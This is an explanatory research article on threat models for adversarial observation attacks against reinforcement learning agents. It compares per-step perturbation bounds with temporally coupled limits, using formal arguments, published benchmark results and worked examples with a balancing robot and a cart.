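# Temporally coupled and history-dependent observation attacks on reinforcement learning agents

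## How observation attacks on reinforcement learning agents are modelled

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. An observation attack falsifies what the agent sees without changing the world itself. For example, an attacker could shift the GPS coordinates that a self-driving car receives, so that the car steers as if it were somewhere else. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists observations as one of five attack targets, along with the environment, rewards, actions and policy. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) focuses on observations because an attacker often has no authority to change the underlying state.

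Researchers have to specify limits on what an attacker can do before they can train or test a defense. Most have set these limits separately for each time step.

### The balancing robot

Take a two-wheeled robot that has to stay upright. Its *state* at time step $t$, written $s_t$, is everything about the physical situation that matters for what happens next: how far the body leans and how fast the lean is changing. Its *action* $a_t$ is the torque it sends to the wheels. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that turns what the robot sees into an action, or into a probability for each action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Say the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step on which it is still standing. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

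$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state. Together, the states, actions, rewards, discount, and probabilities of moving from one state to another form a Markov decision process (MDP).

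Now suppose that the tilt reading may be wrong by up to 0.1 radians, a little under six degrees, in either direction. The body leans 0.04 radians to the right, but the sensor reads 0.06 to the left. The policy responds as it was trained to for a left lean, so the wheels make the real rightward lean worse. The robot is then closer to falling when the next false reading arrives.

### The state-adversarial decision process

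*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), the model of observation attacks that later work has mostly used. The SA-MDP adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of observations that an attacker may show the agent when the true state is $s$.

1. The environment is in the true state $s_t$, and the attacker sees it.
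2. The attacker picks an observation $\tilde{s}_t$ from $B(s_t)$.
3. The agent sees only $\tilde{s}_t$ and draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t)$.
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from $s_t$, the true state, under that action.

The attacker can stand for the worst measurement error that a sensor, such as a cheap gyroscope, could produce, so the model applies even when nobody is attacking. It differs from two older models that look similar. In a robust MDP, the adversary changes how the environment behaves, which suits a robot whose mass or leg length differs from the simulator's. In a partially observable MDP, the readings are noisy, but the noise has fixed probabilities, so it cannot represent a worst case.

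Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker follows a fixed, deterministic rule that depends only on the current state, and they left attackers with memory to future work. They proved that even against this restricted attacker, the agent may have no optimal memoryless policy, a result that later motivated the use of history-dependent policies.

They also measured the damage on tasks that include one similar to the balancing robot, in which a simulated cart keeps a pole upright and a perfect score is 1000. An agent trained with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, scored 1000 without an attack and 92 under the strongest attack they tried, at a distortion limit of 0.3 in normalized units (not radians). Their remedy was a smoothness penalty, applied during training if the agent's action changes much anywhere within $B(s)$. They justified it with a theorem showing that the value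 an agent loses to the best possible attacker is at most a constant times the largest difference between its action probabilities at a true state and at any observation permitted there. Under attack, the agent scored 1000 with one version of the penalty and 423 with the other.

### The per-step bound, and what "independent" means

$B(s)$ could be any set, but in practice it is nearly always a ball around the true state:

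$$\lVert \tilde{s}_t - s_t \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Most experiments set the per-step bound using the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which no single coordinate of the observation may be off by more than $\epsilon$. For the robot's tilt, $\epsilon = 0.1$. For Atari games, where the observation is an image with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues used $\epsilon = 1/255$, a difference of one brightness level on an ordinary display.

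Write $p_t = \tilde{s}_t - s_t$ for the perturbation at step $t$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the sequences of tilt errors open to the attacker are

$$\{(p_0, \dots, p_{T-1}) : |p_t| \le 0.1 \text{ for every } t\} = [-0.1, 0.1] \times \dots \times [-0.1, 0.1].$$

An attack is called independent when the set of allowed errors is a product of per-step sets, so any error allowed at one step can be combined with any errors allowed at the others. The robot's reading may be 0.1 too far right at one step and 0.1 too far left at the next, even if the robot takes a hundred readings a second. It may also be 0.1 too far right for the entire episode. The attack still counts as independent in that case, even though the errors are as strongly related as possible, because the term refers to the rules for which errors are allowed, not to the statistics of the errors the attacker chooses. Liang, Sun and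 colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, call the same assumption "non-temporally-coupled" and identify it as the standard one in the field.

An independent attacker can also plan. If the agent's policy is fixed, the value that the best attacker leaves it satisfies a Bellman equation, which is an equation that ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow:

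$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s') \bigr].$$

The attacker chooses the reading $\tilde{s}$ that minimises the average value of the bracket, which contains both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the robot's next state. A small misreading that does not lower the robot's immediate reward is therefore still useful to the attacker if it leads to a fall ten steps later. The product structure keeps the equation this simple because the perturbation chosen at one step does not affect which perturbations are available at later steps. Against a memoryless agent, the attacker therefore needs only the current true state, and a memoryless attacker can be optimal.

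Most early attacks distorted each observation separately, without planning across steps. They used the distortion that most disturbed the agent's action at that moment, as one would to fool an image classifier. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks "myopic", and Qiaoben and colleagues built a small grid world that shows how they fail. The grid has one exit worth +1 and one worth −1, and to reach either, the agent must move right from the same cell. An attack that prevents this move keeps the agent away from both exits, so it can never cause the worst outcome. The attacker would have done better to leave the agent alone at that cell and mislead it afterwards.

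### Learned attacks and the defenses built around them

An attacker facing a frozen agent has an ordinary MDP to solve, so reinforcement learning can train the attacker too. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network that takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation. The training program clips the perturbation to fit $B(s)$, runs the agent on the result, and rewards the attacker with the negative of the agent's reward. The attacker needs no access to the agent's internals. On the simulated four-legged Ant, older attacks left a standard agent more or less standing still with a small positive return, while the learned attacker made it walk backwards.

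The same paper turned the attack into a defense, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). ATLA trains the attacker against a fixed agent, then the agent against a fixed attacker, and repeats, so the attacker keeps adapting as the agent improves. On Ant, a plain ATLA agent had a return of only 33 under the strongest attack tested. A version with the smoothness penalty and a recurrent network, which carries information forward from past observations, had a return of 3765. In later papers' comparisons, "ATLA" often refers to this stronger version.

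The earlier learned attacker must output a whole false observation, which for a video game is an image. PA-AD, the attack of Sun and colleagues, divides this task in two. A trained network, the director, decides only in which direction to push the agent's choice of action. An optimization step, the actor, then searches the permitted observations for the one that pushes the agent furthest in that direction. The director's problem is far smaller than the earlier attacker's, since a game may have 18 actions but thousands of pixels. It is a theorem that some optimal attack always pushes the policy as far as the bound permits in some direction, so a search over directions can still find an optimal attack. The drawback is that the attacker must know the agent's network. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the earlier learned attack left a standard agent at 20, while PA-AD, with the same amount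 of training and the same tiny $\epsilon$, reduced its score to −21.

PA-ATLA is the ATLA loop with PA-AD as the attacker. It gave better results than ATLA against strong attacks, but it can teach agents odd habits. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) observed that a PA-ATLA agent controlling a simulated two-legged figure in the Walker task had learned to hop on one leg. They suspected that the agent had overfitted to the particular attacker it trained against.

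Their own method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), drops the training partner. For each state it works out a set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s)$ of the actions into which some observation within $\epsilon$ could mislead the agent, and then learns a pessimistic value for each action:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a') \Bigr].$$

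An action's pessimistic value is its reward plus the return that follows if the agent takes the worst reachable action at every later state. Training steers the agent toward actions with a high pessimistic value as well as a high ordinary one, and adds a smoothness penalty that is weighted most heavily in states where a wrong action would do the most harm. Liang and colleagues report that, on Walker, WocaR achieved 20% more return than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the training samples and half the time. The minimum in the formula is taken separately at each step, regardless of the previous perturbation. WocaR therefore models attacks as independent across steps in its objective, and ATLA and PA-ATLA do so in the adversaries they train against, which are constrained only by the per-step bound.

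### How researchers measure robustness

Researchers usually freeze the trained agent, train a fresh attacker against it, and report the agent's average return over a set of attacked episodes. Chance strongly affects results in reinforcement learning, so careful researchers repeat the whole process many times. In the ATLA paper, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and picked the one with median robustness. They then trained between 100 and 200 attackers with different settings against that agent and reported the lowest return that any attack achieved, averaged over 50 episodes.

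Even so, the resulting number is only an upper bound on the true worst case. The worst case is a minimum over every attacker that obeys the limit, and no individual attacker can push the return below that minimum:

$$\tilde{V}_{\pi,\nu}(s) \;\ge\; \min_{\nu'} \tilde{V}_{\pi,\nu'}(s) \quad \text{for any particular attacker } \nu.$$

A high score may mean that the agent is robust. It may also mean that the attacker's training went badly. How wide the gap can be shows in the results of Sun and colleagues on Ant, where they ran two learned attacks at the same $\epsilon$ of 0.15:

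| Agent | No attack | Earlier learned attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5687 | −872 | −2580 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4292 | 2511 | −1296 |
| ATLA (strongest version) | 5359 | 3765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5469 | 3694 | 2986 |

Under the earlier attack, the ATLA agent kept most of its return and scored slightly higher than the PA-ATLA agent. PA-AD removed nearly all of the ATLA agent's return and put it behind PA-ATLA. But PA-AD is not always the stronger attack. On Hopper, a one-legged task, the earlier attack cut the PA-ATLA agent's return to 1529, while PA-AD cut it only to 2521. A defense can look good simply because it was tested against an attack that suits it, which is a reason to distrust any ranking based on one attacker.

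Liang and colleagues raise the same worry in the WocaR paper, warning that estimates from a learned attacker can be "overly optimistic". In theory, their pessimistic value can underestimate the worst-case return but not overestimate it, because their method of computing $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}$ includes every action that an attack could trigger and may include some that no attack could. In practice, a neural network has to learn that value from samples, and its output isn't on the same scale as the actual return. They too compare agents by their returns under trained attackers.

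### Four ways to limit the attacker

Researchers who accept this model can still disagree about how to limit the attacker. One approach keeps only the per-step bound, so the robot's tilt reading may be anywhere within 0.1 of the true value at every step. Liang and colleagues (2023) add a coupling limit, which caps how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next. A third approach sets a budget for the whole episode, which the attacker can use on a few large distortions or spread thinly over many steps. A fourth lets both the attacker and the agent act on everything they have seen and done so far.

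## The case for bounding each step on its own

An attacker who is free to do anything within $\epsilon$ at each step can do whatever a coupled attacker can do, so an agent protected against the first is also protected against the second. This holds even though the per-step bound permits attacks that few real sensors would produce, such as a tilt error that jumps from one extreme to the other at every reading.

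### A guarantee that also covers coupled attacks

Write $J(\pi, \nu)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ against attacker $\nu$. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of all attackers, with or without memory, that keep every perturbation within $\epsilon$. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be those members of $\mathcal{N}$ that also obey the coupling limit, $\lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar\epsilon$. Now take the coupled attacker $\nu_C$ that hurts $\pi$ the most. It belongs to $\mathcal{N}$ too, so the worst attacker in $\mathcal{N}$ does at least as much harm:

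$$\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} J(\pi, \nu) \;\le\; J(\pi, \nu_C) \;=\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{C}} J(\pi, \nu).$$

For a fixed policy, the worst return under coupled attacks cannot be lower than the worst return under independent ones. A proof that a robot's return stays above 500 whenever each reading is within $\epsilon$ of the truth therefore also covers every coupled attack with the same $\epsilon$. The proof holds for any value of $\bar\epsilon$, so the designer doesn't need to know how fast the sensor's errors can change.

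Liang and colleagues, who introduced the coupling limit $\bar\epsilon$, note that coupled and uncoupled attacks are the same when $\bar\epsilon$ is at least $2\epsilon$, because two perturbations of size at most $\epsilon$ can differ by at most $2\epsilon$. For the balancing robot, this threshold is 0.2 radians. As $\bar\epsilon$ shrinks below it, the attacker has fewer options, so the agent's worst-case return can only rise or stay the same.

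In the extreme case, $\bar\epsilon = 0$, the error never changes during an episode, but it can still do a lot of damage. In *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) took an agent trained on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant error to one of its readings at a time. An error of 0.4 in the torso's rotational speed cut the average return from 3548 to 415. A miscalibrated sensor could produce an error like this, and a per-step bound of 0.4 already includes it.

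The same reasoning applies to some attacks that are limited over the whole episode. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) limits the norm of the entire sequence of perturbations to $\epsilon$. No single perturbation can then exceed $\epsilon$, so these attacks also lie inside the per-step set. The argument fails if the episode budget is larger than the per-step bound, because the attacker could use the whole budget on one step.

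The inequality compares the best possible attackers, and a trained attacker may fall well short of the best. It is therefore compatible with Liang and colleagues' argument that a coupling limit can make an attacker stronger, since a smaller set of options is easier to search. If a trained coupled attacker lowers an agent's return further than a trained independent attacker did, the independent attacker's training missed an attack that was available to it. So even a researcher who cares only about the per-step bound has a reason to run coupled attacks, as a second way of searching for the same worst case.

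### What the proven guarantees are worth

Containment extends existing guarantees to coupled attackers, so its practical value depends on how strong those guarantees are. One kind covers the outputs of the agent's network rather than the agent's return. Software based on convex relaxation computes upper and lower bounds on these outputs that hold for every observation in $B(s)$. A coupled attacker must choose from the same set, so the bounds also hold against it.

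Guarantees on the return are much weaker. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, report that the constant in the theorem behind the smoothness penalty was wrong, and prove a version with a corrected one:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \;\le\; \frac{2 \max |R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[ D_{\text{TV}}(\pi, \pi^{\text{wc}})[s] \bigr].$$

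Here $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the agent's policy as the optimal attacker distorts it. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of actions. The expectation is over the states the agent visits when nobody attacks it.

For the balancing robot, with a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the corrected constant is 20,000 and the original is 19,802, so the correction hardly matters. The robot's discounted return can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the attack changes the action probabilities by less than 0.005 on average. Beyond that, the bound doesn't rule out losing the entire return. It is a good argument for training with a smoothness penalty, but few people would use it to certify a robot.

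### Why the worst case is easier to compute

The second advantage of the per-step bound is computational. The proof that Zhang and colleagues give for the attacker's Bellman equation shows exactly where the bound is needed. They write the worst value of state $s$ as a minimum over whole attack rules $\nu$, and split off the first step:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde V(s) &= \min_{\nu} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V_\nu(s')\bigr] \\
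&= \min_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \min_{\nu} \tilde V_\nu(s')\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, the attacker picks a rule for the entire episode. In the second, it picks one reading now and the rest later. The two lines are equal because the attacker can combine any reading in $B(s)$ with any later choices. The inner minimum is then $\tilde V(s')$, which gives the Bellman equation. Under a coupling limit of 0.02, a tilt error of +0.1 now would rule out −0.1 at the next step. The inner minimum would then depend on the reading just shown, so $\tilde V(s')$ could no longer replace it.

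Zhang and colleagues also prove that the equation can be solved by iteration. Starting from any guess for $\tilde V$, each round puts the current guess into the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess. The largest error is multiplied by at most $\gamma$ each round, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it halves within about 69 rounds.

Their example has three states and two actions, and the attacker may show any state in place of any other. Without an attacker, the best policy has a value of 100 from every state. If the attacker always shows a state for which the policy chooses an action that is wrong in the true state, the policy's value falls to 0 everywhere. A policy that chooses either action with equal probability in every state has a value of 50 with or without the attacker, since its behavior doesn't depend on what it observes.

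### Rectangularity

Researchers who study robust MDPs, where the uncertainty is in the environment's behavior, have a name for this property. They start from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which holds all the transition probabilities that an adversary may choose. The set is *s-rectangular* if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{P}_s.$$

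When each state has its own bound, the adversary's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in any other, just as the two coordinates of a point in a rectangle can vary freely. A robot with an unknown payload doesn't have this property. The payload weighs the same whether the robot leans left or right, so fixing the dynamics in one state fixes them in others.

The per-step bound gives a set of this kind. Once the agent's policy is fixed, showing it the reading $\tilde s$ in state $s$ makes the probability of moving to state $s'$ equal to $\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$. Each true state therefore has its own set of possible transition distributions, one for each reading in $B(s)$, and the attacker chooses from each set separately.

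Without rectangularity, computing the worst case can be intractable. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, credit Wiesemann and colleagues with showing that for general convex uncertainty sets, both evaluating a policy and finding the best one are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a short proof for evaluation, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. It turns a known hard puzzle, whether a tour of a graph can visit every vertex exactly once and return to its start, into a question about the worst case:

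1. Each vertex becomes a state, and the agent has only one action, so it makes no decisions.
2. The agent starts at one vertex and earns a reward of 1 each time it is there, and nothing elsewhere.
3. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities along the edges. The probabilities out of each state must sum to one, as always, and the probabilities *into* each state must also sum to one.

The adversary wants to keep the agent away from the rewarding vertex for as long as possible. Under the rule about incoming probabilities, the average time between visits cannot exceed the number of vertices $n$. The return can be as low as $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if a complete tour exists, so anyone who could compute the worst return could tell whether there is such a tour. The third rule ties together the choices in different states. Without it, the set is rectangular and the adversary's best plan is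 easy to find.

The NP-hardness result concerns arbitrary ties between states, so it does not imply that coupled observation attacks are NP-hard to evaluate. A coupling limit is a very orderly tie, because the attacker needs to remember only its previous perturbation. If the state includes that perturbation, the permitted choices at each step again depend only on the current state, and a Bellman equation holds. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers, so including the perturbation increases the attacker's problem from 11 dimensions to 22. Goyal and Grand-Clement likewise found a family of uncertainty sets that link different states and still allow efficient solutions. The per-step bound still has a real computational advantage over a coupling limit, because it gives the attacker a smaller problem to solve.

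Rectangularity also doesn't make it easy to find a good agent. In a rectangular robust MDP, an optimal memoryless policy exists and efficient methods can compute it, because the agent sees the true state. In an SA-MDP the agent doesn't see the true state, and an optimal memoryless policy may not exist. In the three-state example, a policy that always takes the first action is worth 0 from one state and 100 from the other two, while the coin-tossing policy is worth 50 from all three. Zhang and colleagues prove that no memoryless policy in this example is best from every state. The Bellman equation gives only the worst-case value of a given policy.

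### Attackers with memory

There is a gap between the containment argument and the theory of Zhang and colleagues, who left attackers with memory to future work. A coupled attacker has to remember its last perturbation, so a guarantee against memoryless attackers might seem not to cover it.

When the agent is memoryless, an attacker gains nothing by using memory. The worst memoryless attacker is therefore also the worst attacker in $\mathcal{N}$, so the inequality applies.

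Some agents, including the strongest version of ATLA, use a recurrent network, so their actions depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. For these agents, the true state alone doesn't contain all the information relevant to an attacker. A guarantee has to hold against attackers that also track the agent's internal memory. A guarantee proved only against attackers that look at the current state may not extend to coupled attacks.

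### A threat model that researchers share

The third argument is practical. A defense is hard to judge in isolation, and researchers can compare defenses only if they agree on what the attacker may do. The per-step bound is the closest thing they have to an agreement. Chen and colleagues describe a single norm-based set as the most widely used model of perturbations, though they object that it has the same width in every direction and every state. Their proposed replacement varies the width by reading and state, but it still defines a separate set for each state, with no link from one step to the next.

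Other recent papers, some with quite different aims, also bound each step on its own. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in simulation and on a physical mobile robot. It caps the error in each reading at $\epsilon$ and restarts the search for a perturbation at every control step. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) attacks some members of a team of cooperating agents, with a cap of $\epsilon$ on each compromised agent at every time step. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) gives both players memory but keeps the set $B(s)$ for each step. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) includes noise that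 is correlated over time, but only as a random baseline for comparison with the designed attacks.

The whole-episode budget described above is one exception. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies another, a "sticky" adversary that cannot change its distortion of the observation probabilities after choosing it.

A shared model also lets researchers build on each other's theory. The 2026 paper on regularization considers three defenses that began from different ideas: the smoothness penalty, WocaR, and Radial, which trains the agent on an upper bound of its loss under permitted perturbations. For each defense, the paper derives a bound on the return lost to the worst attacker within $\epsilon$. The smoothness penalty appears in all three bounds, which helps explain why adding it to WocaR and Radial had improved robustness in experiments. The bounds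 can be compared because all three defenses define the worst case over the same set of perturbations.

A coupling limit adds a second number for researchers to agree on. Liang and colleagues used the customary $\epsilon$ for each task and set the coupling limit $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of it, "with minor adjustments in some environments". If two papers used different fractions, their results would not measure the same thing.

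Still, the same $\epsilon$ can stand for very different errors in different papers, because Fan and colleagues measure it in the raw units of each sensor, while Zhang and colleagues used normalized units in their control experiments. Its effect also varies within a single task. A constant error of 0.4 in rotational speed nearly disabled the Hopper agent, but the same error in the torso's angle made no visible difference, with a return of 3584. The per-step bound makes comparisons fair between defenses on the same task with the same $\epsilon$, but other comparisons are much less fair.

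### Which policy comes out best

The containment inequality compares a single policy's worst return under coupled attacks with its worst return under independent ones. It does not rank different policies, which limits its use in training, where the task is to choose between policies.

An invented example shows the difference. A cart carries a tall load along a painted line for ten steps. Its true sideways distance from the line is $x_t$ metres, starting at 0, and its sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. If the cart shifts sideways by more than 0.15 metres in a single step, the load topples and the episode ends with no reward for that step. The designer can choose between two memoryless policies. The fast policy earns 1 per step and corrects the whole distance the sensor shows, while the slow policy earns 0.6 per step and corrects 60% of that distance.

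Under the fast policy, the cart's next position is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - (x_t + p_t) = -p_t,$$

so from the second step on, it shifts by $|p_t - p_{t-1}|$. An independent attacker uses an error of +0.1 and then −0.1. The cart shifts by 0.1, then by 0.2, and loses its load on the second step. With a coupling limit of 0.02, no shift after the first can exceed 0.02, and the load is safe. The slow policy never reads a distance greater than 0.2, so it never shifts by more than 0.12, whatever the attacker does.

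| Policy | No attack | Worst coupled attack ($\bar\epsilon = 0.02$) | Worst independent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The inequality holds in both rows, but the slow policy is better against independent attacks and the fast policy is better against coupled attacks. A training method that solved the independent problem perfectly would pick the slow policy, and if the sensor's errors in fact change slowly, the cart would lose 4 points out of 10 for protection it didn't need. Liang and colleagues are describing this loss when they warn that the standard assumption may produce an overly conservative policy, and Goyal and Grand-Clement make a similar complaint about rectangular sets.

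The per-step bound is still useful here because the slow policy earns at least its worst-case return of 6 points, whichever kind of attack it faces. The fast policy's 10 points depend on the attacker obeying the coupling limit. The designer does not need to know the limit exactly, since the fast policy keeps its load for any $\bar\epsilon$ up to 0.15. Above that value, an attacker can topple the load on the second step, and the return drops to 1.

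## The case for limiting how fast a perturbation can change

A designer who knows that a sensor's errors change slowly can build that knowledge into the threat model. Liang and colleagues proposed a way to do so in a paper at the 2024 ICLR conference. Their temporally coupled attacker has to obey two limits at once:

$$\lVert p_t \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert \le \bar\epsilon \quad \text{for every } t.$$

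The coupling limit $\bar\epsilon$ restricts only how fast the error changes, so the tilt reading of a falling robot can still change quickly. No perturbation precedes the first one, so only $\epsilon$ limits it, and the attacker can start the episode with an error of size $\epsilon$.

### How tight the limit is

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.02$, a coupled attacker needs ten steps to move the tilt sensor's error from +0.1 to −0.1, while an independent attacker needs one. Halfway through the ten steps, the sensor is briefly correct.

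The coupling limit restricts the attacker only if it is below $2\epsilon$, which is 0.2 radians for the tilt sensor. At the usual limit of $\epsilon/5$, a full reversal takes ten steps. Liang and colleagues used $\epsilon/10$ in some of the smaller tasks, so a full reversal there takes twenty steps.

### Why a persistent error can do more harm

Liang and colleagues argue that an agent has more trouble balancing when an attacker keeps pushing it in one direction than when the pushes alternate between left and right. This can be true, for example, if a robot smooths its tilt signal by averaging the last ten readings. An error that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 then averages to zero, while a constant error of +0.1 passes through unchanged.

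Machines that respond slowly do something similar without any filter. Imagine a cart that follows a painted line and corrects, at each step, a tenth of the sideways distance that its sensor shows:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,(x_t + p_t) = 0.9\,x_t - 0.1\,p_t.$$

Under a constant error of 0.1 metres, the cart settles 0.1 metres to one side of the line. Under an alternating error of the same size, it eventually trembles about half a centimetre to either side. If the error swings back and forth as fast as a coupling limit of 0.02 allows, the effect is between these two.

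| Error, at most 0.1 in size | Largest average error over ten tilt readings (radians) | Cart's largest distance from the line, once settled (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates at every step | 0 | 0.005 |
| Swings as fast as the coupling limit permits | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |

This example shows that for some machines the coupling limit removes only attacks that were already weak. It does not show that the limit gives the attacker any new power, because an independent attacker can also hold its error constant. The fast cart with the tall load is different, since a constant error does it no harm and it loses the load only if the error reverses suddenly.

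Other work on attacks also supports using persistent perturbations. In their survey, Wu and colleagues describe a comparison in which constant attacks did more damage than attacks that treat each frame separately. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) studies perturbations that depend on neither the state nor the observation, which amounts to a coupling limit of zero. It requires that the attacker be able to work in real time, which is easier when the perturbation doesn't have to be recomputed for every frame.

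*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a recurring theme in the field, which is that perturbations compound along a trajectory, unlike in supervised learning, where a model handles each input separately. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an attack meant to exploit this, using a network that looks back over short, medium and long stretches of the episode. The long view keeps the perturbations coherent so that their effects build up, and the short view helps the attacker find a perturbation that flips a critical decision at once. This design gives mixed support for a limit on how fast perturbations can change. The attack aims for coherence because that is expected to hurt the agent, but it also aims for short-term fluctuations, and a tight limit would rule out the most abrupt ones.

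### What the attacker has to remember

Zhang and colleagues' attacker shows the same false reading whenever the robot is in the same true state. A coupled attacker can't always do this, because the errors it can choose also depend on its last error. If its last error was +0.1, it can only choose an error between +0.08 and +0.1, and if its last error was −0.1, it can only choose one between −0.1 and −0.08.

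Adding the previous perturbation to the attacker's state solves this problem. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) sets out the attacker's MDP for the case without a coupling limit. With a coupling limit and a memoryless agent, the same construction works as follows:

1. The attacker's state is the pair $(s_t, p_{t-1})$.
2. The attacker chooses a perturbation $p_t$ that is no larger than $\epsilon$ and no further than $\bar\epsilon$ from $p_{t-1}$.
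3. The agent sees $s_t + p_t$ and acts on it.
4. The environment moves to $s_{t+1}$, and the attacker's next state is $(s_{t+1}, p_t)$.

Each choice now depends only on the current pair, so the attacker has an ordinary MDP to solve and is memoryless again. If $q$ stands for the previous perturbation and $P$ for the environment's transition probabilities, the worst-case value satisfies

$$\tilde V(s, q) = \min_{\substack{\lVert p \rVert \le \epsilon \\ \lVert p - q \rVert \le \bar\epsilon}} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s + p) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s', p)\bigr].$$

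The perturbation $p$ appears twice inside the sum. It determines what the agent sees now and limits what the attacker can do next. A coupled attacker may therefore choose a perturbation that does little immediate harm because it allows a more harmful one later.

In practice the attacker's problem is larger than this, because the agent's actions can also depend on its memory. Liang and colleagues gave all the agents trained with robust methods an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 64 units, which carries 128 numbers from each step to the next. On Hopper, a complete description of the attacker's situation would need 11 numbers for the true state, 11 for the previous perturbation and 128 for the agent's memory. In their pseudocode, the attacker receives only the true state. The attackers use LSTMs too, so they may be able to work out the rest from memory, but an attacker that does this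 badly will be weaker than the worst case.

The agent receives only the sum $s_t + p_t$, not the attacker's pair of state $s_t$ and perturbation $p_t$, so it can't tell how much of the observation is error. Liang and colleagues therefore treat the contest as a partially observable game. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) applies a similar rate limit to the environment's dynamics, but it also considers agents whose state includes the parameters that the adversary is changing.

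Still, the coupling limit gives something to an agent that remembers its last reading. Subtracting one reading from the next leaves an error equal to the change in the perturbation:

$$(\tilde s_{t+1} - \tilde s_t) - (s_{t+1} - s_t) = p_{t+1} - p_t.$$

The robot's tilt reading may be off by 0.1 radians, but subtracting the previous reading from it gives the change in tilt to within 0.02. Against an attacker that perturbs each reading independently, the result could be off by 0.2. A memoryless agent can't do this subtraction unless its observation already includes earlier readings.

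### The argument from realism

Liang and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the coupled attacker. One is that practical sources of uncertainty are "usually coupled across time", as they write in the abstract of *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. Under the per-step bound alone, they point out, an attacker could blow a hard wind to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next, whereas real wind is unlikely to reverse from one second to the next.

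The wind in the example pushes on the robot's body and doesn't affect its sensors, so the example fits attacks on the agent's actions better than attacks on its observations. Liang and colleagues define the same two limits for both. For observations, the argument assumes that sensor errors also tend to change gradually. This is true of a gyroscope that drifts as it warms up, but a loose cable can produce a large error in one step.

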